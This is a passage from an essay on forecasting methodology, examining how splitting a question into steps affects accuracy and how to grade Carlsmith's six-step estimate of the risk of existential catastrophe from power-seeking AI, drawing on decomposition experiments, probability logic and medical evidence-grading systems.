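Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton School to estimate a set of quantities. About half guessed each quantity directly. The others answered several smaller questions, and the researchers combined their answers. To estimate how many Americans dropped out of high school in 1969, for example, these students gave the country's population, the percentage of people in school, the percentage of those in high school, and the percentage of high-school students who dropped out.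 This is close to a chain estimate, except that it starts from a count.

Armstrong and his co-authors measured error as a ratio. If the true answer was 10, guesses of 2 and 50 were both wrong by a factor of 5. Splitting the question gave a lower median error in 11 of their 13 comparisons between the two methods. It helped most with quantities students knew least about. In one group, the median error for the weight of tobacco produced in the United States fell from a factor of 103 to a factor of 2.1. For the number of American families, which students could guess quite well, splitting made almost no difference.

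A larger experiment was less encouraging. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities from 280 people. The table shows the typical error for each quantity, again as a ratio.

| Quantity (United States unless stated) | Correct answer | Error of direct guesses | Error after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
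| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
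| Bushels of wheat produced in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, although only three of those gains were statistically significant. MacGregor and Armstrong say accuracy typically improved roughly 20-fold for these six, a figure they got by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios, which is the natural way to compare them, gives a median improvement of about a factor of four.

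Splitting made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. It also did little to reduce overconfidence. People who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. With splitting, the expected share was 33% and the actual share was 9%.

MacGregor and Armstrong argue that splitting helps with very large numbers because people have no feel for them, and splitting replaces them with percentages and everyday amounts. They expect people to have the same problem with very small numbers, such as one in 10 million. A risk of a few percent isn't extreme in this way, however uncertain it may be. The closest cases in the table are probably the numbers of immigrants and bank failures. People said they knew little about either, but the answers were only in the thousands, and splitting did the most harm to these two estimates. Two questions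 about quantities can't settle how people should estimate a probability, but the results don't support Carlsmith's method.

### When only some of the parts are well known

In theory, splitting a problem should help if people know the parts better than the whole. In his 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor advises forecasters to split a problem only when they can estimate the parts more accurately, or more confidently, than the target. Carlsmith's chain may meet that condition for timelines, but this is much less clear for disempowerment.

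The questions about immigrants and bank failures were mixed in a similar way. Both used the population of the United States, which people knew fairly well. The median estimate of it was off by a factor of 1.97 in the first problem and 1.42 in the second. Suppose the researchers had supplied the correct population instead. Even if every error in it had added to the other errors, the overall error would have fallen only to a factor of about 24 for immigrants and 14 for bank failures. Direct guesses were off by factors of 4.9 and 10.5, so they would still have been better. (This is a rough calculation, since it divides a typical individual error by the error of a median.)

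*Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) reports a study that asked people for probability distributions for quantities from an almanac. Some estimated each quantity directly, some estimated parts that the researchers had chosen, and some chose their own parts. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the researchers gave participants the population figure, and participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. Splitting still had no significant effect on the accuracy of their median estimates or on how well their ranges matched the true values. It mainly changed underestimates to overestimates. The design doesn't isolate the effect of the population figure, so the figure may have helped a little.

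The mathematics of products explains why the condition is hard to meet. Suppose a direct guess has a log SD of σ, and each of n steps has a log SD of s, with independent errors. The product then has a log SD of s√n, so the chain has less random error than the guess only if

s < σ/√n.

For six steps, s has to be below 41% of σ, so the forecaster has to know each step more than twice as well as the whole. If somebody measures one of the six steps perfectly, the limit rises only to 45%, because five uncertain steps remain. If the errors in every pair of steps have a correlation of 0.5, the limits fall to 22% without the measurement and 26% with it.

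For anyone who accepts a value near 95%, the catastrophe step in Carlsmith's chain meets this requirement without any data. The alignment difficulty and disempowerment steps meet it only if the forecaster knows their conditional probabilities much better than the overall risk, and it is hard to see how she could check that.

### Experiments with probabilities

Most of these experiments concern estimates of quantities, which is a little different from multiplying probabilities. A forum post, *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, found only weak evidence on whether multiplying steps improves or worsens forecasts of yes-or-no events. The post relies on a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, in which the clearest successes came from a different kind of splitting, such as separating a series of past figures into a trend and seasonal changes. The review also cites Goodwin and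 Wright's warning that splitting can reduce accuracy when the smaller judgements are less familiar or more complex than the original one.

The post proposes a test in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts in under six hours, some with explicit steps and some without. The test would be worth running, but 70 forecasts would be too few to detect anything but a large difference between the methods.

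There is better evidence for splitting a probability into cases that cover every possibility. The commuter can do this by estimating how often her first train is late, how often she misses her connection when it is late, and how often she misses it when it is on time. She then adds the two cases:

P(missed) = P(late) × P(missed | late) + P(on time) × P(missed | on time).

With the figures from her diary, this is 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 7.1% = 20%. Suppose instead that she has no diary, and any percentage she guesses has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If she guesses the 20% directly, her error is 10 points. If she guesses the three parts with independent errors and combines them, her error is 8.9 points, because errors in the two cases partly cancel. If she looks up how often the first train is late, making that part exact, her error falls to 7.6 points, even though the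 other two parts are still guesses.

In 1988 Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer published *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, which gives a general formula for this kind of random error in a combined estimate, based on the errors in its parts. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by using conditional probabilities based on a related event, as the commuter does with her late train. The estimates built from conditional probabilities were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire.

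This is encouraging for forecasters who use conditional probabilities, but Carlsmith's calculation follows only one case at each step. Apart from a small allowance for other routes, he doesn't estimate the other case, as the commuter does for days when her first train is on time.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Nate Silver reached his 2% forecast for Donald Trump by dividing the campaign into six stages, from the early months, through the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire and the thinning of the field, to the party convention. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this forecast as an example of the *multiple-stage fallacy*, his term for making an event look very unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

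Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake because they don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough to account for the earlier ones having succeeded. He says they also avoid probabilities close to 100%, even when those are right, and forget that the event could happen without every stage occurring.

Trump's win doesn't by itself show that Silver's 2% forecast was wrong, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Silver's low values for the later stages are a better reason to doubt it. If he had given each stage 80% instead of 50%, his forecast would have been 26%.

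Avoiding high probabilities can by itself make the final estimate much too low. If six steps each deserve 95%, their product is 74%, but a forecaster who never goes above 80% will get at most 26%. The problem grows with the number of steps. A forecaster who never goes above 90% can't get a total above 53% from six steps, or above 28% from twelve, however likely the event is.

In the experiments with quantities, the errors went in the opposite direction, and at least three-quarters of the split estimates for Argentine immigrants were too high. Both results might be explained by people avoiding extreme percentages. Getting from about 250 million Americans to 2,800 immigrants requires some very small fractions, so people who avoid them will choose fractions that are too large. When the true values in a chain are close to 100%, the same habit leads people to choose percentages that are too low,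 which makes the product too small.

A long chain of steps can give a figure that is too low or too high, depending on whether the true values of the steps are nearer to 100% or to zero. Optimists and pessimists about AI disagree about those values. David Thorstad, who gave alignment difficulty 0.1%, could say that people who answer 40% are too high because they avoid extremes.

### The dispute over Carlsmith's framing

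Nate Soares thinks the fallacy affects Carlsmith's estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he writes that his own 77% looks a bit too low, probably in part because he didn't correct for the fallacy when he multiplied the probabilities of his three steps.

Soares also objects to Carlsmith's choice of which outcome to split. Carlsmith lists things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but Soares thinks it may be more natural to treat catastrophe as the default and list the things that must go right to prevent it. Suppose survival depends on four things, and a cautious forecaster gives each an 80% chance. The estimated chance of survival is then 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of catastrophe. The arithmetic is as sound as Carlsmith's, but the forecaster's reluctance to give probabilities near 100% now raises the risk estimate instead of lowering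 it.

In his review, Eli Lifland makes the related complaint that Carlsmith's steps lead readers to imagine one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would succeed. They can easily forget how many developers there might be. If 20 developers each had an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them would avoid it would be 36%. Lifland would like people to ask how we could reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity, just as players of strategy board games often think about positions from which they would be confident of winning.

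Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters and that his report could have emphasized it more. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future in general would be too broad, because the estimate would also have to cover the misuse of well-behaved AI systems and risks unrelated to AI.

His main reply to the charge of multiplying too many steps is that not splitting a claim is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. Somebody who pictures a vivid disaster may never notice that it depends on five separate developments. In the online discussion of his report, one forecaster with experience of geopolitical questions said similarly that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a war after a border clash, and that going through the steps usually lowers their estimate.

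Carlsmith also tried a version with only three steps, and it still gave about 5%. That is weak evidence that the number of steps isn't responsible for his low figure, because he already knew the longer version's result when he chose the values. Soares's estimate is stronger evidence, since he used the same three steps and got 77%. Soares took the size of the gap as a sign that they disagreed about AI, and not only about method. Carlsmith likewise doubted that many of his critics would accept his values for the steps and reject only the multiplication.

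The complaint about missing routes is harder to judge. Carlsmith argued that nearly any catastrophe of the kind he meant would satisfy his last three steps, and that his timelines step is a fairly weak requirement. The most likely exceptions would be catastrophes that occur even though the incentives to build APS systems are weak, or even though safe systems are not much harder to build. He doubted that such cases make up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5.1% would be the other half, and the total would be just over 10%. Better data on when APS systems will arrive would not show how much of the risk comes from these cases.

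Some superforecasters gave totals higher than the product of the probabilities they gave for the steps. They may have been correcting for all this, but that correction would also have been a judgement.

### Choosing the wrong steps

An estimate can also go wrong because the chain has the wrong structure, even if every value is reasonable. Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, warn that the result can depend significantly on how far an analyst splits a quantity and how she recombines the parts.

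Froolow gave an example in a second essay, written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. He complained that people who estimate AI risk work hard on the values of the steps but very little on the structure of the chain. The only fully specified model he could find was Carlsmith's, in which each step either happens or doesn't and the order of events is fixed. But researchers might completely solve the alignment problem before a dangerous system causes a catastrophe, or only afterwards, when it would be too late.

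To allow for this, Froolow replaced the fixed chain with a simulation of which event would happen first. Each run drew random times for an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment, and an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic or a permanent dictatorship, and the earliest event decided the outcome. This change lowered the estimated risk of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%.

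He had made no new measurements, and the times were opinions too, because the inputs came from his 2022 survey. The change still altered the result by a factor of almost 1.5, about as much as raising Carlsmith's timelines step from 65% to 100%.

The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Carlsmith's later steps are conditional probabilities, so a careful respondent should already have allowed for the chance that somebody solves alignment in time. If Froolow's respondents did that, his model counts that chance twice. He also treats alignment as a single event that removes the risk permanently, which he admits is probably unrealistic. A solution that only reduced the risk would probably lower the estimate by less. Some of the reduction may also come from runs in which something else destroys humanity before an AI can, which doesn't make humanity any safer.

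More measurement of AI progress would give both models a better value for one of their inputs, but their estimates would still differ, and we still wouldn't know which structure is right. Who chooses the steps may not matter much, at least for ordinary quantities. Henrion and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the steps they chose and the steps their participants chose. In a side experiment with 22 people, Armstrong and colleagues found that people who chose their own steps did somewhat worse, but the difference wasn't significant.

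MacGregor recommends splitting the same problem in several ways and combining the answers into one estimate. People seem inclined to do something similar already. In an earlier experiment that MacGregor and Armstrong describe, people who had estimated a quantity by two different methods usually settled on a figure between the two. For AI risk, it may be more useful to examine the gap between the estimates before combining them. If a forecaster gets 5% by listing what must go wrong and 59% by listing what must go right, the two answers contradict each other, and averaging them would hide the contradiction.

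## Rules for grading a conclusion drawn from evidence of unequal quality

A forecaster can say both how likely an event is and how good her evidence is. Suppose the commuter found from a diary that 30% of her trains were late, but only guessed that she misses her connection 50% of the time when that happens. Multiplying the two still gives 15%, but she should trust that answer less than if she had counted both. The simplest rule for grading such a mixture is the *weakest-link rule*, which gives a conclusion no higher grade than the worst-supported step it needs, so her 15% would be graded as a guess.

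### The minimum and the sum

The philosopher John Pollock states the rule precisely in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001). He sets the strength of a deductive argument, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, equal to the support for its weakest premise.

Most arguments about the future are less secure, because new evidence could overturn the conclusion even if every premise is true. Pollock deals with this by turning each uncertain inference into an extra premise. For Carlsmith's timelines step, one premise might be that METR's time horizon will reach a working year, and another that if it does, APS systems will be feasible. The second premise is the bridging judgement, and it is only as strong as the reasons for it. The step can't get a better grade than that judgement, however carefully METR measures the horizon.

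Pollock denies that this kind of strength is a probability. A hundred independent premises, each 99% likely, have only a 37% chance of all being true. If support worked like probability, he argues, nobody could justifiably draw a conclusion from all hundred together. Yet an engineer will calculate the size of a girder from a hundred independent measurements. He makes the same objection to Dempster–Shafer theory, in which the Beliefs for independent steps also multiply.

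The philosopher Ernest Adams kept the probabilities. In 1975 Adams and Levine defined the uncertainty of a proposition as the probability that it is false. They stated a theorem that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The proof is short. If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So

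P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)].

When the conclusion is that all the premises are true, its probability can be no higher than that of the least probable premise. Adams's theorem gives the lowest probability the conclusion could have.

| Premises | Adams's lower limit | Product, if independent | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| Five at 0.99 and one at 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
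| A hundred at 0.99 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

The three figures nearly agree in the second row because one premise carries almost all the uncertainty. In the other rows, the doubt is spread over many premises that each look sound, and the minimum doesn't reflect how it builds up. With two premises at 0.9, the limits are 0.8 and 0.9. With ten, they are 0 and 0.9, but the minimum is 0.9 in both cases. *Degradation in Probability Logic* describes a similar effect in other forms of inference, called *degradation*, in which adding premises widens the range of possible probabilities for the conclusion.

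Pollock's engineer is a weaker example than it seems, because she doesn't need all hundred measurements to be right. Small errors partly cancel, and girders have a safety margin, so "this girder will hold" can be far more probable than "every measurement is correct". This is consistent with Adams's theorem, which sets only a lower limit on the conclusion's probability. If one wrong measurement would make the bridge collapse, a 37% chance that all hundred were right would be a strong reason not to build it. Carlsmith's chain is like that bridge, because it requires all six things to happen.

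The minimum rule also needs an additional principle to handle lotteries. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one certain winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. The minimum for "every ticket will lose" is therefore 0.999999, although the claim is certainly false. Adams's sum is a million times one in a million, or 1, so the premises don't guarantee the conclusion any probability above zero. Pollock avoids the false conclusion with a separate principle, *collective defeat*. The claims that individual tickets will lose jointly contradict the known fact that one will win, and none is better supported than the others, so he rejects them all.

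If each ticket instead has its own independent one-in-a-million chance of winning, there may be no winner, so "Every ticket will lose" no longer contradicts anything known. The minimum is still 0.999999, but the probability that every ticket will lose is 37%.

Adams's sum gives the exact chance that a chain fails if each step counts only the cases where it is the first to fail, because those cases don't overlap. In Carlsmith's chain, the timelines step has a 35% chance of failing. The chance that the timelines step holds and the incentives step fails is 0.65 × 20%, or 13%. For the remaining four steps, the chances of failing first are 31%, 7%, 8% and 0.3%, in order. The unrounded chances add up to 94.9%, which leaves Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1% for the whole chain. The lowest of his six step probabilities is 40%, almost eight times that estimate.

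Pollock never meant his strengths as probabilities, so none of this refutes him, and they don't behave like probabilities. If a reason of strength 0.8 supports rain and another of strength 0.5 opposes it, he subtracts the second from the first, so "rain" keeps a strength of 0.3 and "no rain" has zero. The probabilities of the two would have to add up to 1. *An analysis of critical-link semantics with variable degrees of justification* reports that Pollock kept the minimum in his later theory, and it criticises the subtraction. A claim ends up at zero whether the evidence against it is equally strong or much stronger, and the result doesn't show which.

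His rule therefore measures how much support remains for a conclusion at the end of an argument. It is reasonable to want to know this about a chain estimate, as long as nobody uses the result to place bets.

A step's grade also depends on how the support for it combines. Pollock doubts that two reasons for a belief automatically justify it more than one does. If two people say that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, the second report adds support when people there speak independently. It would count against the story if people there confirmed each other's claims only when the claims were made up. Similarly, if ten experts put the probability of disempowerment at 40% after reading the same paper, their agreement doesn't raise that step's grade much.

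### Grading a chain of medical evidence

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommends for or against preventive care, such as screening tests, for people without symptoms. The rules described here come from its July 2017 manual. KSL's *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee* reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. named eight new members in September 2026, so the task force's methods may change.

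The best evidence for a screening test is a large trial that offers it to some people and not others, then compares their health. Often there is no such trial, so the Task Force asks whether the test finds the disease, whether early treatment changes an intermediate measure such as blood pressure, and whether that change makes people live longer or better. It rates the evidence on each question as convincing, adequate or inadequate. If this chain of evidence has a clear gap and no direct trial makes up for it, the Task Force rates the overall certainty as "low", however good the other evidence is.

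The link from an intermediate measure to health serves much the same purpose as a bridging judgement, and the Task Force is strict about it. According to the manual, convincing evidence for this link is very unlikely. Even a strong association would probably not be adequate if it came only from studies that measured people at a single point in time. Forecasters have been less strict about the link between software tasks and the power to take over the world.

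The Task Force can rate a chain of evidence inadequate even when each link is adequate, so it doesn't simply take the lowest rating. In its review of screening for cognitive impairment, it found adequate evidence that some treatments improved some measures. But it found little evidence that the improvements made a meaningful difference to patients, and no good data on outcomes such as how patients and their families make decisions. It rated the evidence of benefit inadequate overall.

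The links also have to fit together. If the commuter counted late trains in winter and missed connections in summer, the product of the two could be wrong even if both records were excellent. Several imperfect studies can also fit together so well that they are more convincing as a whole than individually. The weakest-link rule doesn't adjust the grade in either case.

When a link lacks evidence, the Task Force can sometimes fill the gap with a strong argument from biology, which it must publish. It doesn't substitute expert opinion, according to Krist (2018). A forecaster who writes 40% for disempowerment is filling the gap with expert opinion. Under the Task Force's rules, Carlsmith's chain would therefore have low certainty, however much data there was on timelines.

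### Keeping the grade apart from the number

In 2007 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force stopped calling its overall evidence good, fair or poor and began to rate certainty instead. *Estimating Certainty and Magnitude of Net Benefit* explains the change. The Task Force separately rates the size of the benefit, minus any harm, then combines the two ratings in a grid, where A is the strongest recommendation and D advises against the service.

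| Certainty | Substantial benefit | Moderate | Small | Zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient |

Good evidence can establish that a test is useless, so a high grade for the evidence doesn't mean a large benefit. Likewise, a probability of 5% can be very well supported, if it comes from an insurer's accident records, or hardly supported at all. In the bottom row, where certainty is low, the Task Force won't estimate the size of the benefit and can tell doctors only that it is unknown.

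Intelligence analysts can seldom stop there, because an official may have to act on poor evidence within days. American agencies therefore report both how likely something is and how confident they are in that judgement. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their analytic standards, words for likelihood correspond to ranges of percentages, so "likely" means 55% to 80%. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

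"Low confidence" can mean several things. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), divide confidence into three dimensions: the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion (how far apart sensible people's estimates could be), and responsiveness to new information (how much the estimate could move if more evidence came in).

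Two estimates of 50% can differ in how reliable the evidence is, how much people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. For a fair coin landing heads, the evidence is reliable, nobody disagrees, and there is nothing more to learn before the toss. An estimate that a building contains a secret weapons laboratory might rest on one doubtful informant, the analysts might be split, and an inspection tomorrow might settle the question. An official should probably wait a day before bombing the building, but would gain nothing by waiting to bet on the coin. Friedman and Zeckhauser found in an experiment that each of these three factors separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions.

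METR's measurements make the evidence for Carlsmith's timelines step more reliable, and new results that could change the estimate arrive every few months. The measurements haven't removed the disagreement about timelines. Carlsmith's reviewers gave that step values from 10% to 90%, although they did so before most of these measurements existed. Their values for the disempowerment step included 0.5% and 95%. The disempowerment step also has no direct evidence, and it is hard to name an observation that would substantially change the estimate before it was too late to matter.

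The weakest-link rule deals mainly with reliability. A government that hears only that the 5% estimate has a low grade can't tell whether to wait for better evidence or whether none is coming.

### When the weak step hardly matters

One objection to the weakest-link rule is that it ignores how much the weak step affects the result. Suppose researchers had excellent data for the first five steps of Carlsmith's chain and only opinion for the sixth, catastrophe. Changing the probability of that step within the range of 80% to 100% would barely change the product, but the rule would still give this chain the same grade as one based entirely on opinion.

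Medical researchers have a version of the rule that avoids this. GRADE is a system for rating medical evidence that more than 110 organisations use. In 2021, *GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues) extended it to evidence from models. Some of these models contain dozens of equations, but the simplest just multiplies two numbers. If 10% of patients would have a stroke without treatment, and a drug prevents a fifth of those strokes, it lowers the risk by 0.10 × 0.20, or two percentage points.

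Under their rule, a model's result can't get a higher grade than the worst-supported input *to which the result proved sensitive*. Researchers can test for sensitivity by changing one input at a time, or by changing them all together and calculating measures of importance such as Sobol' indices. They also have to decide what counts as sensitive. In health economics, for example, they might ask whether a treatment would still be worth its price after an input changes.

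Suppose an official wants to know only whether the risk in Carlsmith's chain is above 1%. The table replaces Carlsmith's six values, one at a time, with the superforecasters' median for that step. The products are calculated from the published values.

| Step | Carlsmith's value | Superforecasters' median | Product after this one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
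| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

Only the change to disempowerment takes the product below 1%. By this test, the disempowerment step limits the grade but the catastrophe step doesn't, even though nobody has data for it. If the official's threshold were 3%, the high-impact failures and catastrophe steps would limit the grade too. The same estimate can therefore deserve different grades for different decisions. This is sensible, but readers learn little from a grade without a stated purpose.

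The timelines step doesn't take the product below either threshold. With David Wallace's 10% for that step, the product would fall to 0.8%, and timelines would also count toward the grade. But disempowerment would still have the worst evidence, so even perfect data on timelines would not change the grade.

This example also shows two problems with testing one step at a time. The result depends on which alternative values the analyst tries, so a forecaster who tries only values close to her own may find that no step matters. Two steps can also matter together when neither matters alone. Changing both high-impact failures to 25% and catastrophe to 40% lowers the product to 0.8%, although neither change does so by itself.

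Brozek and colleagues say that an input limits the grade only if the result has "proved sensitive" to it. For a chain with several opinion steps, it seems safer to presume that every weakly supported step matters until somebody shows that it doesn't. An analyst should also be willing to grade below the limit when there are many weak steps, as with the ten premises at 0.9, because the rule sets only a maximum.

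A forecaster could try to evade any such rule by leaving out the steps with no data. Brozek and colleagues anticipate a similar problem and recommend describing the ideal model first, so that its contents don't depend on which data are available. They also grade the credibility of the model separately from that of its inputs, so a model with six well-measured steps would not get a high grade if they were the wrong steps. This matters for AI risk because, as Froolow's two models showed, the structure of the chain can change the answer about as much as the data can.

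The grade also depends on what the forecaster concludes from the chain. An estimate of the risk of extinction from an asteroid needs an opinion about whether a large impact would kill everyone, so it gets that opinion's grade. An upper limit on that risk needs only the astronomers' rate of large impacts, so it can get a much better grade. The Task Force sets limits in a similar way. A preventive service can't relieve more suffering than the disease causes, and for aneurysm screening, the Task Force took the results in male smokers at leading hospitals as the most that ordinary clinics could expect.

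Forecasters who want a well-supported claim about AI can do the same with timelines. They can then say that the product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is no higher than the first, which he puts at 65%.

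## Whether a mixed estimate is a hybrid or a judgement

A grade shows how far to trust a number like Carlsmith's 5.1%, but readers may also want to know what kind of number it is. It is based partly on trend data but mostly on opinion, so "hybrid" and "judgement" both sound reasonable.

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer distinguished collecting the inputs to a prediction from combining them. People can use judgement in either stage without using it in the other. For example, suppose a parole board wants to predict whether a prisoner will commit another crime. An officer interviews him and rates how dangerous he seems, and a clerk counts his past convictions. The board can then weigh the rating against the count informally or put both into a formula.

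Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the two ways of combining information to make a prediction. In the clinical method, somebody thinks the information over and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a formal procedure such as an equation produces the answer.

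| | Combined by judgement | Combined by formula |
|---|---|---|
| Judged inputs | A forecaster's overall hunch about AI risk | Six opinions multiplied together |
| Measured inputs | A doctor's diagnosis from test results | A car insurer's premium from accident records |

Carlsmith's chain belongs in the right-hand column, mostly in the top row. Someone who calls his result a judgement may not disagree with someone who calls it a calculation, because the first is describing the inputs and the second is describing the multiplication.

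Studies of parole have generally found that statistical methods predict reoffending better than interviewers do. This doesn't necessarily favour a chain over a direct guess, because those researchers could compare each prediction with what the prisoner went on to do, whereas nobody can check Carlsmith's inputs that way. Combining the inputs in a formula doesn't correct any that are wrong.

### Where existing classifications put it

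Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards and classified the methods behind them. One category, toy models, includes estimates made by multiplying the conditional probabilities of a chain of events that each have historical precedents. It contains Hellman's estimate of nuclear war and the estimates of a pandemic from enhanced influenza. Another category, individual judgement, includes estimates by people who break a risk into parts and judge each part themselves. Every source they found on AI relied at least partly on opinion.

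The categories predate Carlsmith's report. His chain has the form of a toy model, but most of its events have no precedent, so it fits better under individual judgement. But Hellman's chain has the same defect, since no crisis has ever led to a full-scale nuclear war. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, had earlier described Hellman's estimate differently, as a more sophisticated *subjective* assessment that used historical frequencies as an ingredient. Both descriptions are accurate, which suggests that the categories weren't designed for mixed cases.

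Being called a model wouldn't earn Carlsmith's chain much anyway. The table shows how Beard and colleagues rate some of the methods.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Individual judgement | Low to medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Averaged expert opinion | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Medium | Low |
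| Adapted scientific models | High | High | High | Very low |

A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked events, with a table of conditional probabilities for each event. Individual judgement does slightly better than toy models on rigour and slightly worse on uncertainty.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) observed that the methods with the best results are the hardest to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, agreed but thought researchers could easily improve both the results and the ease of use. More important for mixed estimates, Baum explains in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that an analyst has to study both how likely an event such as a nuclear war is and how severe it would be. Records of past crises may help with the likelihood but do almost nothing to show whether civilisation would survive, so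 a single label for the product of the two can properly describe only one of them.

### If one opinion can move the total

The simplest position is that a single step based on opinion makes the whole estimate a judgement. It relies on three claims: no evidence fixes the value of that step, any change in its value changes the final estimate in proportion, and an estimate that someone can move to any value by changing their opinion is itself an opinion.

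The first claim is true by the definition of "opinion step", and the second is arithmetic, but the total still has an upper limit. With the other steps unchanged, Carlsmith's product can't exceed 12.8%, whatever probability anyone gives to disempowerment. Anyone who dismissed the asteroid estimate as mere judgement would also lose its ceiling, which is the most useful part of it.

The argument would also make an insurer's premium a judgement, because the insurer's choice of comparable drivers is an opinion and can change the premium by 20%. The word "judgement" would then no longer distinguish one kind of estimate from another.

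A defender can answer that a 20% difference is tolerable but a factor of 40 isn't. That is sensible, but it changes the position, in much the same way that the weakest-link rule had to be changed. The presence of an opinion step is no longer enough to classify the estimate, and somebody has to work out how far the opinions can move the total.

### What the data rule out

The argument for calling the estimate a hybrid is that data limit the plausible values of at least one step, and therefore of the product. On this view, an estimate limited by evidence in this way is more than a judgement.

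Data do sometimes rule out a plausible total. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a method developed at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They say there is too little data on harm from AI to validate most risk models, but make an exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the estimated rate. A forecaster whose chain implied several such attacks a year would have to revise it, however reasonable each step looked.

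A measured step in Carlsmith's chain also limits the final estimate, but the limit excludes almost nothing. If trend data had fixed the timelines step at 80%, the final estimate could still be anywhere from 0% to 80%, which includes even Nate Soares's 77%. The chain is therefore a hybrid only in the sense that somebody used data to make it.

The word "hybrid" also doesn't indicate how many of the steps were measured. It applies equally to a chain with five measured steps and one opinion and to a chain with one measured step and five opinions. Readers may take it to mean something halfway between a measurement and a guess, which would greatly overstate how much Carlsmith's 5.1% rests on measurement.

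### An explicit model

Others care more about the structure than the inputs. Writing out a chain means specifying what has to happen, in what order and with what probability, so other people can criticise, change and test it. On this view, a chain is a model even if every value in it is an opinion. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define AI risk modelling as building scenarios that lead from hazards to harms and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. Carlsmith's six steps fit that definition fairly well.

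The example that best supports this view is an interactive version of his chain, built by members of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project in Analytica, a program for drawing and running models. They describe their approach as model-based. A user can enter her own six probabilities or a reviewer's, add a spread to each, and see how the result changes. She can also add general reasons for trusting or distrusting this kind of argument, such as the mixed record of earlier predictions of catastrophe, and choose how much weight to give them relative to the chain.

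An explicit structure helps people find mistakes. When a user widens the spread around Carlsmith's values, the median result falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. The lower median makes it look as if greater uncertainty reduces the risk. The builders note that the effect reverses if the chain lists what must go right for humanity to survive, so the median falls because of how the chain is laid out, not because of anything about AI.

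Participants in a workshop on the model found a gap in its chain of steps. Even if alignment is hard, some developers might manage it, and their systems might help defend everyone else. Anyone estimating the later steps therefore has to average over worlds with and without such defenders, which is difficult. Several participants suggested splitting the alignment difficulty step into the chance that somebody builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one.

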